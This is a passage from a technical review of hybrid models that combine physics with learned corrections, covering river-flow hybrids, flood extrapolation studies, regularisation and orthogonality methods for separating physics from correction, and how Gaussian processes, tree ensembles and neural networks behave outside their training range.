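They first tested the measure on artificial rivers. A one-tank model with outflow $S^{1.2}/24$ generated the flows, and networks then learned to set the parameters of various storage models to match them. Given the true equations, the network held the parameters almost constant and recovered their true values. Given a tank with a linear outflow, or two linear tanks in a row, it varied the parameters strongly. When the equations contained an unnecessary threshold, the network set it to zero and found the correct values of the other parameters. All these hybrids fitted the flow almost perfectly, but their entropies differed. The true model had the lowest entropy, followed by the one with the extra threshold, then the plain LSTM, and the two wrong structures had the highest.

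Measured by entropy, the physics usually made the network's task harder on the real British rivers. The plain LSTM had the lowest entropy in 91 per cent of basins, and its median was −151.2, against −128.2 for the Nonsense hybrid, −113.1 for SHM and −111.0 for Bucket. All three storage models brought the entropy below the LSTM's in only 11 of the 671 basins.

Of the three hybrids, Nonsense had the lowest median entropy and the lowest skill, while Bucket had the highest of both. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues explain that a rigid structure such as Bucket takes more effort to overcome than a loose one that training can easily reshape. Low entropy can therefore mean either that the physics is sound or that it was easy to override, and only the parameter traces can show which. The comparison across all basins is also harder to interpret because the models differed in skill, whereas they all predicted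 the artificial rivers equally well.

An anonymous referee objected that entropy does not establish whether a model's physics is correct. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues replied in their *Author's response* (2025) that the networks are identical, so differences in entropy must come from the storage models. They also added a test in which the network could vary only one of SHM's eight parameters. The entropy rose above that of the full SHM hybrid, though the predictions were only slightly better than those of SHM with fixed parameters. They interpret this as the network compensating for flaws in the whole model through one parameter. But both hybrids used the same physical equations, so entropy also depends on how the engineer connects the network to them, which partly supports the referee's objection.

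The entropy measure can still help to find constraints worth keeping when it is used with the skill scores and parameter traces. The reply to the referee gives two examples. In basin 94001, SHM alone scored 0.926, the LSTM 0.935 and the SHM hybrid 0.957, and the hybrid had lower entropy than the LSTM (−128.56 against −121.26). Basin 85001 shows a similar pattern, with SHM alone at 0.900 and the hybrid at 0.923. In both basins the physics predicted well on its own and also reduced the network's activity, as a sound constraint should. The artificial test is useful evidence too, because the network set the superfluous threshold to zero, which showed that a simpler model was correct. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues say they do not oppose hybrid modelling, but want engineers to check how training has changed the physics before relying on it.

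Another of their experiments comes closer to the additive form. They ran each storage model with fixed parameters and gave its predictions and internal states to an LSTM, which then predicted the flow. The LSTM can ignore this baseline, whereas the network in an additive hybrid would have to cancel it. Accuracy approached but did not exceed that of the plain LSTM. Output from the Nonsense model lowered the network's entropy in nearly 80 per cent of basins, so a baseline can be useful even if it describes the mechanism incorrectly, perhaps because it supplies a delayed version of the rainfall. Frame (2022), a dissertation on the US National Water Model, also found no evidence that hybrids outperform pure deep learning. Unlike the purely learned models, its hybrids lost accuracy in basins without flow records.

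### Floods larger than any in the training data

The British tests used new years on familiar rivers, so they provide little evidence about extrapolation. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, tested extrapolation with 34 years of records from 531 basins in the United States. For each river they estimated the 5-year flood, the daily flow that the river has a one-in-five chance of exceeding in a given year. They trained on years that stayed below that level and tested on years that exceeded it. They separated training and test periods by 365 days because the LSTM takes in a year of weather at a time. This left 9,489 years of river records for training and 3,429 for testing.

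The physical model was HBV, a widely used storage model that the researchers calibrated separately for each river. In the hybrid, one LSTM set the parameters of 16 parallel copies of HBV. The prediction was the average of their flows after a further delay step. Only two parameters in each copy could change from day to day, so this LSTM had less freedom over each copy than the networks in the British study.

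Over all days in the test years, the median efficiency was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV. Most of those days were not floods, so the researchers also scored 17,580 individual peaks by their percentage error. For peaks between the 5-year and the 25-year flood, which were larger than anything in that river's training data, the LSTM was slightly better than the other two. Beyond the 25-year flood, the LSTM and the hybrid were about equal. Above the 50-year flood, all three models had errors close to 60 per cent, and the researchers concluded that none could reproduce these peaks satisfactorily.

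The hybrid did have a small advantage on the most extreme floods, because a plain LSTM's predictions have a ceiling. The LSTM computes its prediction as $b + \sum_i w_i h_i$, and each hidden state $h_i$ lies between −1 and 1, so the prediction can never exceed $b + \sum_i |w_i|$. After training on the smaller floods, this ceiling was 83.9 millimetres a day, and the highest flow the LSTM predicted was 78.9. A few observed floods were above 200. HBV's tanks have no upper limit, and water that enters them has to come out, so the hybrid could predict higher peaks. Its advantage was clearest in the wet Pacific Northwest, where seven of the ten basins with the largest errors had 100-year floods above the LSTM's ceiling.

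The physics also caused errors. HBV cannot send rain directly into the river, which probably explains why the LSTM did better in dry regions, where intense rain runs straight off the surface. During intense rain, the hybrid's network pushed one of its two adjustable parameters to the limit of its permitted range and could not compensate any further. In some of the largest floods, the recorded rainfall was less than the water that flowed down the river, so no model that conserves water could have matched the peak without snowmelt.

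Acuña Espinoza and colleagues are cautious about the hybrid's advantage, and found no strong evidence of a significant difference in how well it and the LSTM extrapolate. In the three rarest categories of flood, the difference between them was smaller than the variation from retraining either network with a different random start. Removing the large floods from training also lowered the LSTM's ceiling artificially, because a forecaster would normally train on every flood available.

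A second group found that a closely related hybrid had a clear advantage on extreme floods, where the earlier flood study had found almost none. Song, Sawadekar and colleagues (2026), in *δHBV1.1p-hydroDL*, tested a newer HBV hybrid on unseen floods in a similar collection of basins, and it outperformed an LSTM for events at or above the 5-year level. The advantage grew with the rarity of the flood, and the hybrid had the smaller peak error in 80 per cent of events at or above the 50-year level. They suggest that the water balance and the simple drainage equations keep the hybrid from underestimating peaks as much as an LSTM does. They also found that the choice of loss function, the measure of error that training minimises, affected the hybrid more than the LSTM. Chaopeng Shen, a member of the group, had raised the disagreement while the earlier study was under review, and pointed to differences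 between the two groups' software. In the *Response to CC1*, the earlier study's researchers defended both their version of the hybrid and their experiments.

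## Training methods that fix the division between physics and correction

The river hybrids show that a network can model effects that engineers meant the physics model to capture. To prevent this, engineers add a rule that picks one division between physics and correction from the many that fit the data equally well. The rule may set the order of training, limit the size of the correction or its overlap with the physics, or specify the correction's expected shape.

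### Fitting the physics first

The simplest and most common method is to fit the physics model first, choosing the $\theta$ that minimises $\sum_i (y_i - f(x_i;\theta))^2$, and then freeze $\theta$ before training the correction. If the weights and biases of the correction network's output layer are set to zero, the hybrid starts out identical to the fitted physics model. The hidden layers keep their random weights, so the output layer can still learn.

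Carli, Clement and colleagues (2026) followed this procedure in *Hybrid System Identification of Electric Freight Transition Dynamics* to imitate a simulator of the switch to electric lorries. Their baseline was a set of short polynomial equations, fitted to the simulator's output, for the rates of change of 12 quantities. They froze these equations, trained a zero-initialised network to correct the rates, and finally unfroze the equations and trained both together. During training, the ratio $\|g\|/\|f\|$ of the correction's size to the baseline's began at 0.0036 and settled at about 0.14, which they take as confirmation that the network makes only local corrections.

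An average ratio can hide places where the network contributes most of the prediction. The simulator contains abrupt switches that smooth polynomials cannot follow, and Carli and colleagues say that predictions there depend mainly on the network. On the training runs, the error was at most about 4 per cent of each quantity's standard deviation. On runs from new starting conditions, it reached 30 per cent for the quantity that was hardest to fit, though the model still predicted 9 of the 12 quantities closely.

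Initialising the correction at zero does not fix the division between physics and correction, because training can still change it. Freezing the fitted physics parameters does fix it, but assumes that the best-fitting parameters are the true ones. This assumption fails for the simple machine, because a lower efficiency can partly account for the effect of friction.

### Penalising the size of the correction

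Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2021), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, train both parts together and look for the smallest correction that still fits. They call the method APHYNITY. For a system with state $s$, it solves

$$\min_{\theta,\,g}\ \|g\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{ds}{dt} = f(s;\theta) + g(s)$$

along the recorded trajectories. Since $g$ is whatever the physics leaves over, this amounts to finding the member of the physics family that lies nearest to the true dynamics.

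A smallest correction exists if the family is "proximinal", meaning every function has at least one nearest member in it. The split is unique if the family is a Chebyshev set, in which every function has exactly one nearest member. Suppose the truth is $2x$ and the baseline is $\theta x$. If $\theta$ can be any number, the nearest member is $2x$ and the correction is zero. If $\theta$ can only be 1 or 3, the corrections $x$ and $-x$ are equally small, so the split is not unique. When size is measured by the mean square, any closed convex family is a Chebyshev set, including families of baselines that are linear in unrestricted parameters. All the families in the APHYNITY experiments were Chebyshev sets. The theorem makes the function $f$ unique, but it does not distinguish between parameter values that produce the same function.

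Yin and colleagues present these conditions as guaranteeing the correct decomposition and the proper physical parameters. But that holds only if the real missing effect is the smallest correction that fits the data. When the baseline is linear in its parameters, the correction with the smallest mean square is the residual of a least-squares fit. So if the hybrid fits exactly, APHYNITY gives the same $\theta$ as fitting the physics first, including the wrong efficiency for the simple machine.

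### Making the correction orthogonal to the physics

Two functions are orthogonal over a region if their product averages to zero there. At $\theta^*$, the value with the smallest squared error, a small change in any parameter $\theta_k$ cannot reduce that error further, so its derivative is zero, which gives

$$\int \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_k}(x;\theta^*)\; g(x)\, d\mu(x) = 0$$

The measure $\mu$ sets how much weight each input gets, and is often uniform over the experimental region. For the baseline $\theta x$, the condition means that the correction has no component proportional to $x$.

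Plumlee built this condition into Kennedy and O'Hagan's method in 2017. His orthogonal Gaussian process replaces the covariance function $k$ with

$$k^*(x,x') = k(x,x') - h(x)^{\top} H^{-1} h(x')$$

as Kuppa, Panesi and colleagues (2026) write it in *Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes*. Here $h(x) = \int \nabla_\theta f(x')\,k(x,x')\,d\mu(x')$, and $H$ is the double integral of $\nabla_\theta f(x)\,\nabla_\theta f(x')^{\top} k(x,x')$, with the gradients taken at $\theta^*$. Every function drawn from the new process satisfies the condition. The calculation needs the simulator's gradients, which, as *Calibration of inexact computer models with heteroscedastic errors* (2019) points out, are often hard to obtain from a slow simulator. Tuo (2017), in *Adjustments to Computer Models via Projected Kernel Calibration*, proved that a closely related method does converge to $\theta^*$,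 unlike Kennedy and O'Hagan's original.

Györök, Schoukens and colleagues (2025), in *Orthogonal-by-construction augmentation of physics-based input-output models*, do the same for neural networks. Their baseline is $\phi(x)\theta$, a weighted sum of known terms, and $x$ may include past outputs, so the method covers systems that change over time. Let $\Phi$ hold the known terms at all the training inputs and $F$ the network's raw outputs there. They regress the network on the physics and subtract the part that the physics could have supplied:

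$$\tilde F = F - \Phi\,\theta_{\text{aux}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{aux}} = (\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^{\top}F$$

The result is orthogonal to the physics on the training data at every stage of training, with no penalty strength to tune. Because $\tilde F$ cannot imitate any part of $\Phi\theta$, the squared error separates into two sums, and the best $\theta$ is the one that an engineer would get by fitting the baseline alone. Its error, apart from noise, is

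$$\hat\theta - \theta_{\text{true}} = (\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^{\top}\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the true missing effect at the training inputs. The method recovers the true parameters only if that effect is itself orthogonal to the physics.

Györök and colleagues tested this on simulated data from $y = 0.01 + u - 0.5u^2 + 0.1u^3$. The baseline was $\theta_1 u + \theta_3 u^3$, so a small network had to learn the constant and the quadratic term. They drew 512 inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, then added the same inputs with their signs reversed, which makes the missing terms exactly orthogonal to the baseline. The results below use noisy training data and ten random starts for the network.

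| Training method | Parameter error | Prediction error on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 0.1952 | 0.000586 |
| Orthogonal correction | 0.0089 | 0.000535 |

The parameters became about 22 times more accurate, but the predictions hardly changed. The test inputs came from the same normal distribution as the training inputs, so the experiment provides no evidence about extrapolation.

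The gain in parameter accuracy also depends on the mirrored inputs. When Györök and colleagues moved the mean of the inputs from 0 to −0.01, the parameter error no longer went to zero, no matter how much data they used. According to their error formula, this shift of one-thirtieth of a standard deviation changes the estimate of the cubic coefficient from 0.1 to about 0.155, even with unlimited data.

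They suggest that engineers who suspect a particular missing effect, such as air drag, could design the experiment so that the effect is orthogonal to the baseline. This is not always possible. Drag on an object moving at velocity $v$ is proportional to $v|v|$. If the baseline already includes friction proportional to $v$, the product of the two is proportional to $|v|^3$, which is positive whenever the object moves, so it cannot average to zero as orthogonality requires.

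In a second simulation, of a mass on a damped spring, Györök and colleagues compared their exact construction with two penalties. The first discouraged overlap between the network and the physics. As they strengthened it, the physical parameters became nearly as accurate as with the exact construction, but predictions became slightly less accurate. The second discouraged the parameters from moving away from the engineer's initial guesses, so a strong penalty preserved those guesses. Choosing a penalty's strength is hard in practice because prediction error can be measured on validation data but parameter error can't.

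Kuppa and colleagues did test predictions outside the range of the data. They fitted a straight line as the baseline to 20 noisy points between −1 and 1, drawn from the cubic $2 + 2x + 3x^2 - 5x^3$. The line stayed close to the least-squares fit with the orthogonal Gaussian process, but not with the ordinary one, even when they increased the data to 1,000 points. Far from the data, the orthogonal hybrid's predictions had a standard deviation of about 1, the value they had assumed for the correction in advance. The ordinary method gave wider intervals there because it left the slope of the line uncertain.

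The narrower intervals are no improvement in this example. Dense, even data between −1 and 1 would give the line $3 - x$, which predicts 0 at $x = 3$, where the true value is −100. Both methods' intervals would miss that value, but the orthogonal method's imply more confidence in an equally useless prediction. Kuppa and colleagues argue that a meaningful stand-alone baseline is especially valuable for extrapolation. That holds when the baseline's form remains roughly right beyond the data, but a straight line is the wrong form here.

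They also extended orthogonality to corrections inside a model's equations. In one test, the baseline described a substance that drifts, spreads and reacts, but its source term was incomplete. Placing the Gaussian process in the source term cut the largest error from 0.4 to 0.008 and gave an accurate estimate of the baseline's only parameter. *Learning-based augmentation of first-principle models* (Hoekstra, Györök and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general structure for dynamic systems that covers both parallel and serial hybrids, and uses a physics-guided penalty to handle the surplus parameters.

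### Building in the expected shape of the error

As with the simple machine and the falling ball, an engineer can build knowledge of how the physics fails into the correction itself. With a Gaussian process, the calculation resembles Plumlee's. If the baseline is exact at $x = 0$, the engineer conditions the process on $g(0) = 0$. For the covariance function $\sigma^2 e^{-\phi(x-x')^2}$, this gives

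$$k_0(x,x') = \sigma^2\left[e^{-\phi(x-x')^2} - e^{-\phi(x^2 + x'^2)}\right]$$

The variance is then zero at $x = 0$ and rises towards $\sigma^2$ further away, so the correction can change the prediction only where the engineer doubts the physics. The same method handles a known slope at a point. A condition on the sign of the slope is harder to impose, and one simple approach is to discard random draws that violate it.

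Such knowledge can conflict with the orthogonality requirement. Friction in the simple machine always reduces the output, so the product of $x$ and the true residual is negative at every positive effort and cannot average to zero. An orthogonal correction would have to add work at some levels of effort, which friction never does. An informed prior is therefore the better choice when the sign of the missing effect is known, provided the knowledge is right.

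*General Bayesian L2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021) describes a less specific prior, due to Gu and Wang, that makes large total errors improbable regardless of where they occur. This prior is a Bayesian analogue of the size penalty and requires no knowledge of the mechanism.

### Inspecting what a penalty selects

Most of these rules take the form of a **regulariser**, a term $R$ that training minimises along with the prediction error $L$, usually as $L + \lambda R$. Takeishi and Kalousis point out that a flexible network fits the data equally well for every $\theta$, so the choice of $\theta$ depends only on $R$. Two regularisers can therefore lead to different parameters but equally accurate predictions.

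They therefore propose examining $R$ before minimising it. The engineer first gives the network $\theta$ as an extra input, so that it can supply a suitable correction for any parameter value. Training then draws $\theta$ at random from a plausible range and minimises the average prediction error, with little or no regularisation. The engineer can then plot $R$ over a grid of parameter values without retraining. A clear minimum means that the regulariser determines the parameters, while a flat direction means that it leaves a parameter undetermined.

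Their simplest example uses data from $\sin x + \cos x$ and the baseline $a\sin(x+c)$. Penalising the size of the correction selects $a = \sqrt2$ and $c = \pi/4$, which makes the baseline reproduce the whole signal. If the real physics were $\sin x$ and the missing effect $\cos x$, this unique answer would be wrong. Penalising the correlation between the two outputs instead leaves a curve of equally good values for $a$ and $c$. Also requiring the two parts to be equally large leaves two solutions: the baseline is $\sin x$ and the correction $\cos x$, or the other way round. Choosing between them requires knowledge from outside the data.

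The same problem appeared in a simulation of two chemicals that react and diffuse. The baseline modeled only diffusion, whose true coefficients were 0.0015 and 0.005, and the network had to learn the reaction. The size penalty, which earlier studies had used for this kind of system, did not have its minimum at the true coefficients. The product of the size and correlation penalties had a local minimum there, but Takeishi and Kalousis do not recommend it, because nobody would know the true values in a real application.

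With measurements of algae and the tiny animals that eat them, the size penalty barely changed as the algae's growth rate varied. Takeishi and Kalousis conclude that one should not interpret the estimate of that rate without further evidence. Plotting the penalty is a practical way to find such estimates, although it becomes difficult with many parameters. They also warn against choosing a regulariser and then estimating the parameters with it on the same data.

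### What happens when the inputs shift

A correction's size and its orthogonality to the baseline are both computed as averages over a set of inputs, normally the training inputs, so both can change when the inputs do. Suppose the truth is $2x + x^2$, the baseline is $\theta x$, and the training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1. The smallest correction and the orthogonal correction are then both $x^2$, with $\theta = 2$. The table makes the favorable assumption that the correction still follows $x^2$ when the inputs move to the range from 1 to 3. An overlap of 0 means the correction and the baseline are orthogonal, and 1 means they are proportional.

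| Quantity | Inputs from −1 to 1 | Inputs from 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size of $2x$ (root mean square) | 1.15 | 4.16 |
| Typical size of $x^2$ (root mean square) | 0.45 | 4.92 |
| Overlap between $x$ and $x^2$ | 0 | 0.98 |
| $\theta$ that either rule would select | 2 | 4.31 |

On the new inputs, the correction is larger than the baseline and almost proportional to it. Both rules would give a different $\theta$ on these inputs, although the system has not changed and the hybrid's predictions are still perfect. So a correction that is small and orthogonal to the baseline on the training data does not guarantee that the physics will dominate on other inputs.

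Real networks rarely keep following the right formula outside the training range, and when they don't, a unique split between physics and correction does not ensure a unique extrapolation. For example, two networks in the construction of Györök and colleagues could have raw outputs of $x^2$ and $x^2 + 3x$ on a training range from −1 to 1. The projection subtracts nothing from the first and $3x$ from the second, so both hybrids recover $\theta = 2$ and agree throughout that range. If each raw output stays constant beyond $x = 1$, at 1 for the first network and 4 for the second, then at $x = 3$ the first hybrid predicts $6 + 1 = 7$ and the second predicts $6 + 4 - 9 = 1$, while the true value is 15. The second hybrid has the correct physical parameter but extrapolates with a slope of −1, because the subtracted term $3x$ keeps growing after the network's output levels off.

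An engineer who knows which inputs to expect can compute the penalty on those instead of the training inputs. Takeishi and Kalousis's regularisers allow this because they need inputs but no measured outputs, and Györök and colleagues note that their projection can use a synthetic data set. This makes the correction small or orthogonal on the expected inputs. But without measurements there, the penalty acts on network outputs that may have little to do with the true residual.

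## What a learned correction returns outside its training range

A hybrid model's prediction far from its training data depends on a correction that training does not directly constrain there. That correction depends heavily on the type of learner. A Gaussian process, an ensemble of decision trees and a neural network can fit the same residuals equally well but return quite different corrections outside the training range.

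### When the hybrid beats the baseline

If $r(x)$ is the true residual, the baseline's error at $x$ is $|r(x)|$ and the hybrid's error is $|r(x) - g(x)|$. The hybrid is therefore better than the baseline at $x$ only if

$$|r(x) - g(x)| < |r(x)|$$

Squaring both sides gives $g^2 < 2rg$, which holds when $g$ lies between 0 and $2r$. The correction must have the right sign and be less than twice the right size. When the baseline is badly wrong, the correction can be far off and still help, but when the baseline is right, any non-zero correction makes the prediction worse. By hour 60, the ageing catalyst's correction was 39 percentage points, more than twice the true residual of about 15.

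Over a set of inputs, the hybrid has a smaller mean squared error than the physics model alone if the average of $g^2$ is less than twice the average of $rg$, where $g$ is the correction and $r$ is the residual. If the correction is unrelated to the residual on new inputs, so that $rg$ averages to zero, it adds error there however well it fitted the training data.

To compare the learners, suppose the baseline is $2x$, the truth is $2x - 0.3x^2$, and the data cover inputs from 0 to 2. The residual is $-0.3x^2$, which reaches −1.2 at the edge of the data. Suppose also that every learner fits the residual perfectly up to that edge, and we want a prediction at $x = 5$, where the truth is 2.5 and the baseline gives 10.

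### Gaussian processes and tree ensembles

A Gaussian process with mean zero estimates the residual at a new input $x$ as

$$g(x) = k(x)^{\top}\,(K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\, r$$

Here $r$ lists the measured residuals, $K$ holds the covariances between the training inputs, $k(x)$ holds the covariances between those inputs and $x$, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the noise variance. With the common covariance function $\sigma^2 e^{-\phi(x-x')^2}$, every entry of $k(x)$ shrinks towards zero as $x$ moves away from the data, so the correction shrinks too and the hybrid returns to the baseline. The uncertainty of the process also grows with distance from the training data, as *Mixing Data-Driven and Physics-Based Constitutive Models using Uncertainty-Driven Phase Fields* (2025) notes for a process of this kind used to model materials.

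How soon the correction fades depends on $\phi$, which the engineer usually estimates from the same data. Suppose the only measurement is the noise-free residual of −1.2 at $x = 2$. With $\phi = 1$, the correction is −0.44 at $x = 3$ and practically zero at $x = 5$. With $\phi = 0.04$, which describes a slowly varying residual, it is still −0.84 at $x = 5$. With several measurements, the correction may continue the local trend before it returns toward zero. If the covariance function doesn't decay with distance, as with a linear one, the correction doesn't return to zero.

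*Nuclear-physics-guided Gaussian Processes* (2026) points out that fitting a zero-mean Gaussian process to the residuals is mathematically the same as fitting the data directly with the physics model as the process's mean. The predictions, variances and training objective are identical. Away from the data, the process therefore returns to the physics model, and its extrapolation is only as good as that model. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), a review of automated experiments, describes a case in which a simple physical baseline and a learned residual together extrapolated well enough to be useful in the laboratory. In another of its examples, experimenters mapped which blends of two polymers separate, using the cloudiness of thin films as data. The process's mean was a separation curve from the Flory–Huggins model, which has adjustable parameters. If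 the data in such a set-up pull those parameters to wrong values, the process returns to a wrong curve.

A tree ensemble's correction instead becomes constant outside the training range. A decision tree divides the inputs into boxes and predicts one constant in each, a random forest averages many trees, and a boosted ensemble adds them up. *On the reduction of negative-weight events in MC@NLO with Machine Learning techniques* (2026) explains that the output of both kinds of ensemble is constant until the input crosses a box boundary in at least one tree, where it generally jumps. Trees place their boundaries between training points, so the output has no more jumps beyond the outermost points. In the example, the correction stays near −1.2 beyond the training range, and the hybrid predicts 8.8 at $x = 5$. With several inputs, the correction can still vary with those that remain in range.

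### Neural networks

The most common unit in simple networks is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs $\max(0, z)$ for a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs. Each unit adds a bend to the network's output, and beyond the last bend the output is a straight line. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that for a very wide two-layer network trained by gradient descent in very small steps, the slope along any ray from the origin approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks like $1/t$ at distance $t$. In the paper's experiments, with networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range with an $R^2$ above 0.99, often starting just beyond the training data.

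In the example, a ReLU correction would continue at a slope of about −1.2, reach −4.8 at $x = 5$, and give a hybrid prediction of 5.2.

Straight-line behaviour helps if the residual is linear, but the network also needs training data in every direction from the origin. When Xu and colleagues restricted some inputs to positive values, or held one fixed, the errors on linear targets became much larger. Centring the inputs on their averages can put data on both sides of the origin, but it cannot supply missing combinations of inputs. The reactor has no hot, dilute runs on record, so the network may learn the wrong slope in that direction even though the true residual is a plane.

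Networks with other hidden units extrapolate differently, and the behaviour of a single unit can be a poor guide to the whole network. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 64 hidden units on $x^2$ between −3 and 3, where the target reaches at most 9. A sigmoid unit levels off on both sides. The network of sigmoid units did too, but at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. If the target had been a residual that stayed at 9 outside the training range, the hybrid would have been off by about 11 on one side and 14 on the other, while the baseline alone would have been off by 9.

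The same researchers tested GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is standard in transformers. A single GELU unit is flat on one side and rises on the other, but the network's output grew in both directions because training produced some units that rise to the left and others that rise to the right. At $x = 200$ the network predicted about 1,100, where the target was 40,000. Of 15 networks of various widths, 14 grew on both sides.

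Networks with many inputs, such as the pixels of an image, often behave differently. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) compared predictions on training-like and unfamiliar inputs across eight data sets of images and text. The more easily a small classifier could distinguish the new inputs from the training data, the closer the predictions came to a constant, which was roughly the best prediction possible without using the input. They traced this drift to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produced internal signals that matched the network's weights poorly and shrank from layer to layer until the network's fixed bias terms dominated the output. They also found exceptions, including inputs deliberately altered to mislead the network, and do not claim to know exactly when the drift occurs.

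For a correction trained with squared error, the best constant is the average residual in the training data. In the example, that average is −0.4 if the data are evenly spread, so a correction that drifted to it would give a prediction of 9.6. If an engineer first fits a baseline with a free offset by least squares, the residuals average zero, so the same drift returns the prediction to the baseline, much as with a Gaussian process.

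Layer normalisation, a common component that rescales the values within a layer to a standard mean and spread, also changes what a network predicts far from its training data. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such layer keeps a network's average prediction over random initialisations within a finite limit at any distance from the data. Without it, some training sets make that average grow without limit. The proofs apply to infinitely wide networks, but ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 128 units behaved as predicted. Those without layer normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with it soon levelled off.

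Levelling off helped in one real test. Ziomek and colleagues trained models to predict a measure of structural similarity on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested them on larger ones. All the models had an $R^2$ of about 0.6 on the smaller proteins. On the larger ones, networks with layer normalisation scored 0.50, plain networks 0.31 and XGBoost, a boosted tree ensemble, 0.27. Tree predictions are also bounded, so bounded output alone does not explain the gain from layer normalisation. The models learned the whole target rather than a residual, and Ziomek and colleagues note that a stable prediction can still be wrong.

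Rocha and colleagues explain the linear and constant patterns by the different settings in which they occur. Predictions tend to keep growing when a network has few inputs, an unbounded numerical output and no normalisation, while normalisation layers or large numbers of inputs favour a constant. Many corrections to physics models take only a handful of measured quantities, so with ReLU or GELU units a straight line is more likely unless the engineer adds normalisation. Networks trained to satisfy the governing equations through their loss function also extrapolate poorly, according to the literature summarised in *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026).

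### Two systems that agree on the data

In the example so far, the residual keeps growing, and the steepest correction does best. Suppose a second system has the same residual up to $x = 2$, but the residual then fades and disappears by $x = 4$. A loss that occurs only at moderate speeds would behave like this. At $x = 5$, the true value is then 10, and the baseline predicts it exactly. The corrections are the same as before because the training data are the same.

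| Correction beyond the data | Correction at $x = 5$ | Hybrid's prediction | Error if the residual keeps growing | Error if the residual vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to zero | 0 | 10 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Drifts to the training average | −0.4 | 9.6 | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Stays at its last value | −1.2 | 8.8 | 6.3 | 1.2 |
| Continues in a straight line | −4.8 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

The ranking reverses from one system to the other. More data from the training range would not help an engineer choose, just as it would not with the two machines that followed the same law up to $x = 4$. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) gives another such pair, $\sin x$ and the ninth-degree polynomial that approximates it. The two differ by less than 0.01 between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, but at $2\pi$ the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9.

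The choice of learner still affects how large the true residual must be for the hybrid to beat the baseline. By the criterion above, the straight-line correction of −4.8 improves on the baseline only if the true residual at $x = 5$ is below −2.4, and the constant correction of −1.2 only if it is below −0.6. The smaller correction helps over a wider range of residuals but removes less error when the residual is large. An engineer who trusts the baseline far from the data would choose a correction that returns to zero, or add a detector that switches the correction off on unfamiliar inputs. If the engineer knows that the missing effect grows, a learner that continues the trend or a formula for the effect would work better.

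A ReLU network trained directly on the output would continue from 2.8 at $x = 2$ with a slope of 0.8 and predict 5.2 at $x = 5$, as the hybrid does. The physics adds nothing to the extrapolation here because the baseline is a straight line, which the network would continue anyway. A tree ensemble trained on the output would predict 2.8, only 0.3 from the truth in the system whose residual keeps growing. The small error is luck, because the true curve peaks at $x = 3.3$ and falls back close to its $x = 2$ height by $x = 5$. In the other system, the same ensemble would be wrong by 7.2 and its hybrid version by 1.2.

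### Whether a residual is easier to learn

People often justify hybrids by saying that the residual is simpler than the full relationship. Liang, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Theory Foundation of Physics-Enhanced Residual Learning*, turned this into theorems, using the Lipschitz constant $L$, which for a smooth function of one input is its steepest slope. They assume that the residual has a smaller $L$ than the target and that its training loss has a lower upper limit, $c$. One theorem concerns approximation by straight segments, which is what a ReLU network does. To keep the total error below $\varepsilon$ for every function with steepest slope $L$ on an interval from $a$ to $b$, the number of segments needed is

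$$P = \left\lceil \frac{L\,(b-a)^2}{4\varepsilon} \right\rceil$$

A residual with a lower $L$ than the target therefore needs fewer segments and a smaller network, at least in the worst case. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with the target $\cos x - \sin x$ and the baseline $\cos x$. Subtracting the baseline lowers $L$ from about 1.41 to 1. The formula suggests a 29 per cent reduction in segments, but the actual reduction for this pair was about 15 per cent, for example from 134 segments to 113.

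A second theorem bounds the difference between a model's expected error on new data and its error on $n$ training examples. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, this difference is at most

$$8CL\,\mathcal R_n + c\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $C$ limits the size of the outputs and $\mathcal R_n$ measures how easily the class of models can fit random noise. Lower values of $L$ and $c$ reduce the bound, which suggests that a residual needs fewer examples, though comparing two upper bounds does not prove that the actual errors differ in the same way. In tests on the movements of automated vehicles, the hybrid was more accurate than a pure network even with considerably fewer samples. The argument that hybrids train faster is weaker. It applies a theorem about finding the minimum of a convex function, and the accompanying example minimises $\cos x - \sin x$ and $-\sin x$ themselves.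 Training a network to fit those functions is a different problem.

None of these results covers extrapolation, because they require new data to come from the same distribution as the training data. The assumption that the residual is less steep than the truth can also fail outside the range where it was checked. In the worked example, the steepest slope for inputs from 0 to 2 is 2 for the truth and 1.2 for the residual. Extending the range to 5 leaves the truth's steepest slope at 2 but raises the residual's to 3. Beyond $x = 3.3$, the residual is steeper than the truth ever gets.

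Even a reliable limit on the residual's slope gives little information far from the training data. If an engineer somehow knew that the slope never exceeds 1.2 in size, a residual of −1.2 at $x = 2$ could still be anywhere between −4.8 and 2.4 at $x = 5$. Its sign is certain only up to $x = 3$. A constant correction of −1.2 is sure to beat the baseline only up to $x = 2.5$, because beyond that the residual could be less than half its size at $x = 2$. With a slope limit of 3, that guarantee ends at $x = 2.2$. The distance beyond the data over which the correction is sure to help is therefore proportional to the size of the last residual and inversely proportional to the slope limit.

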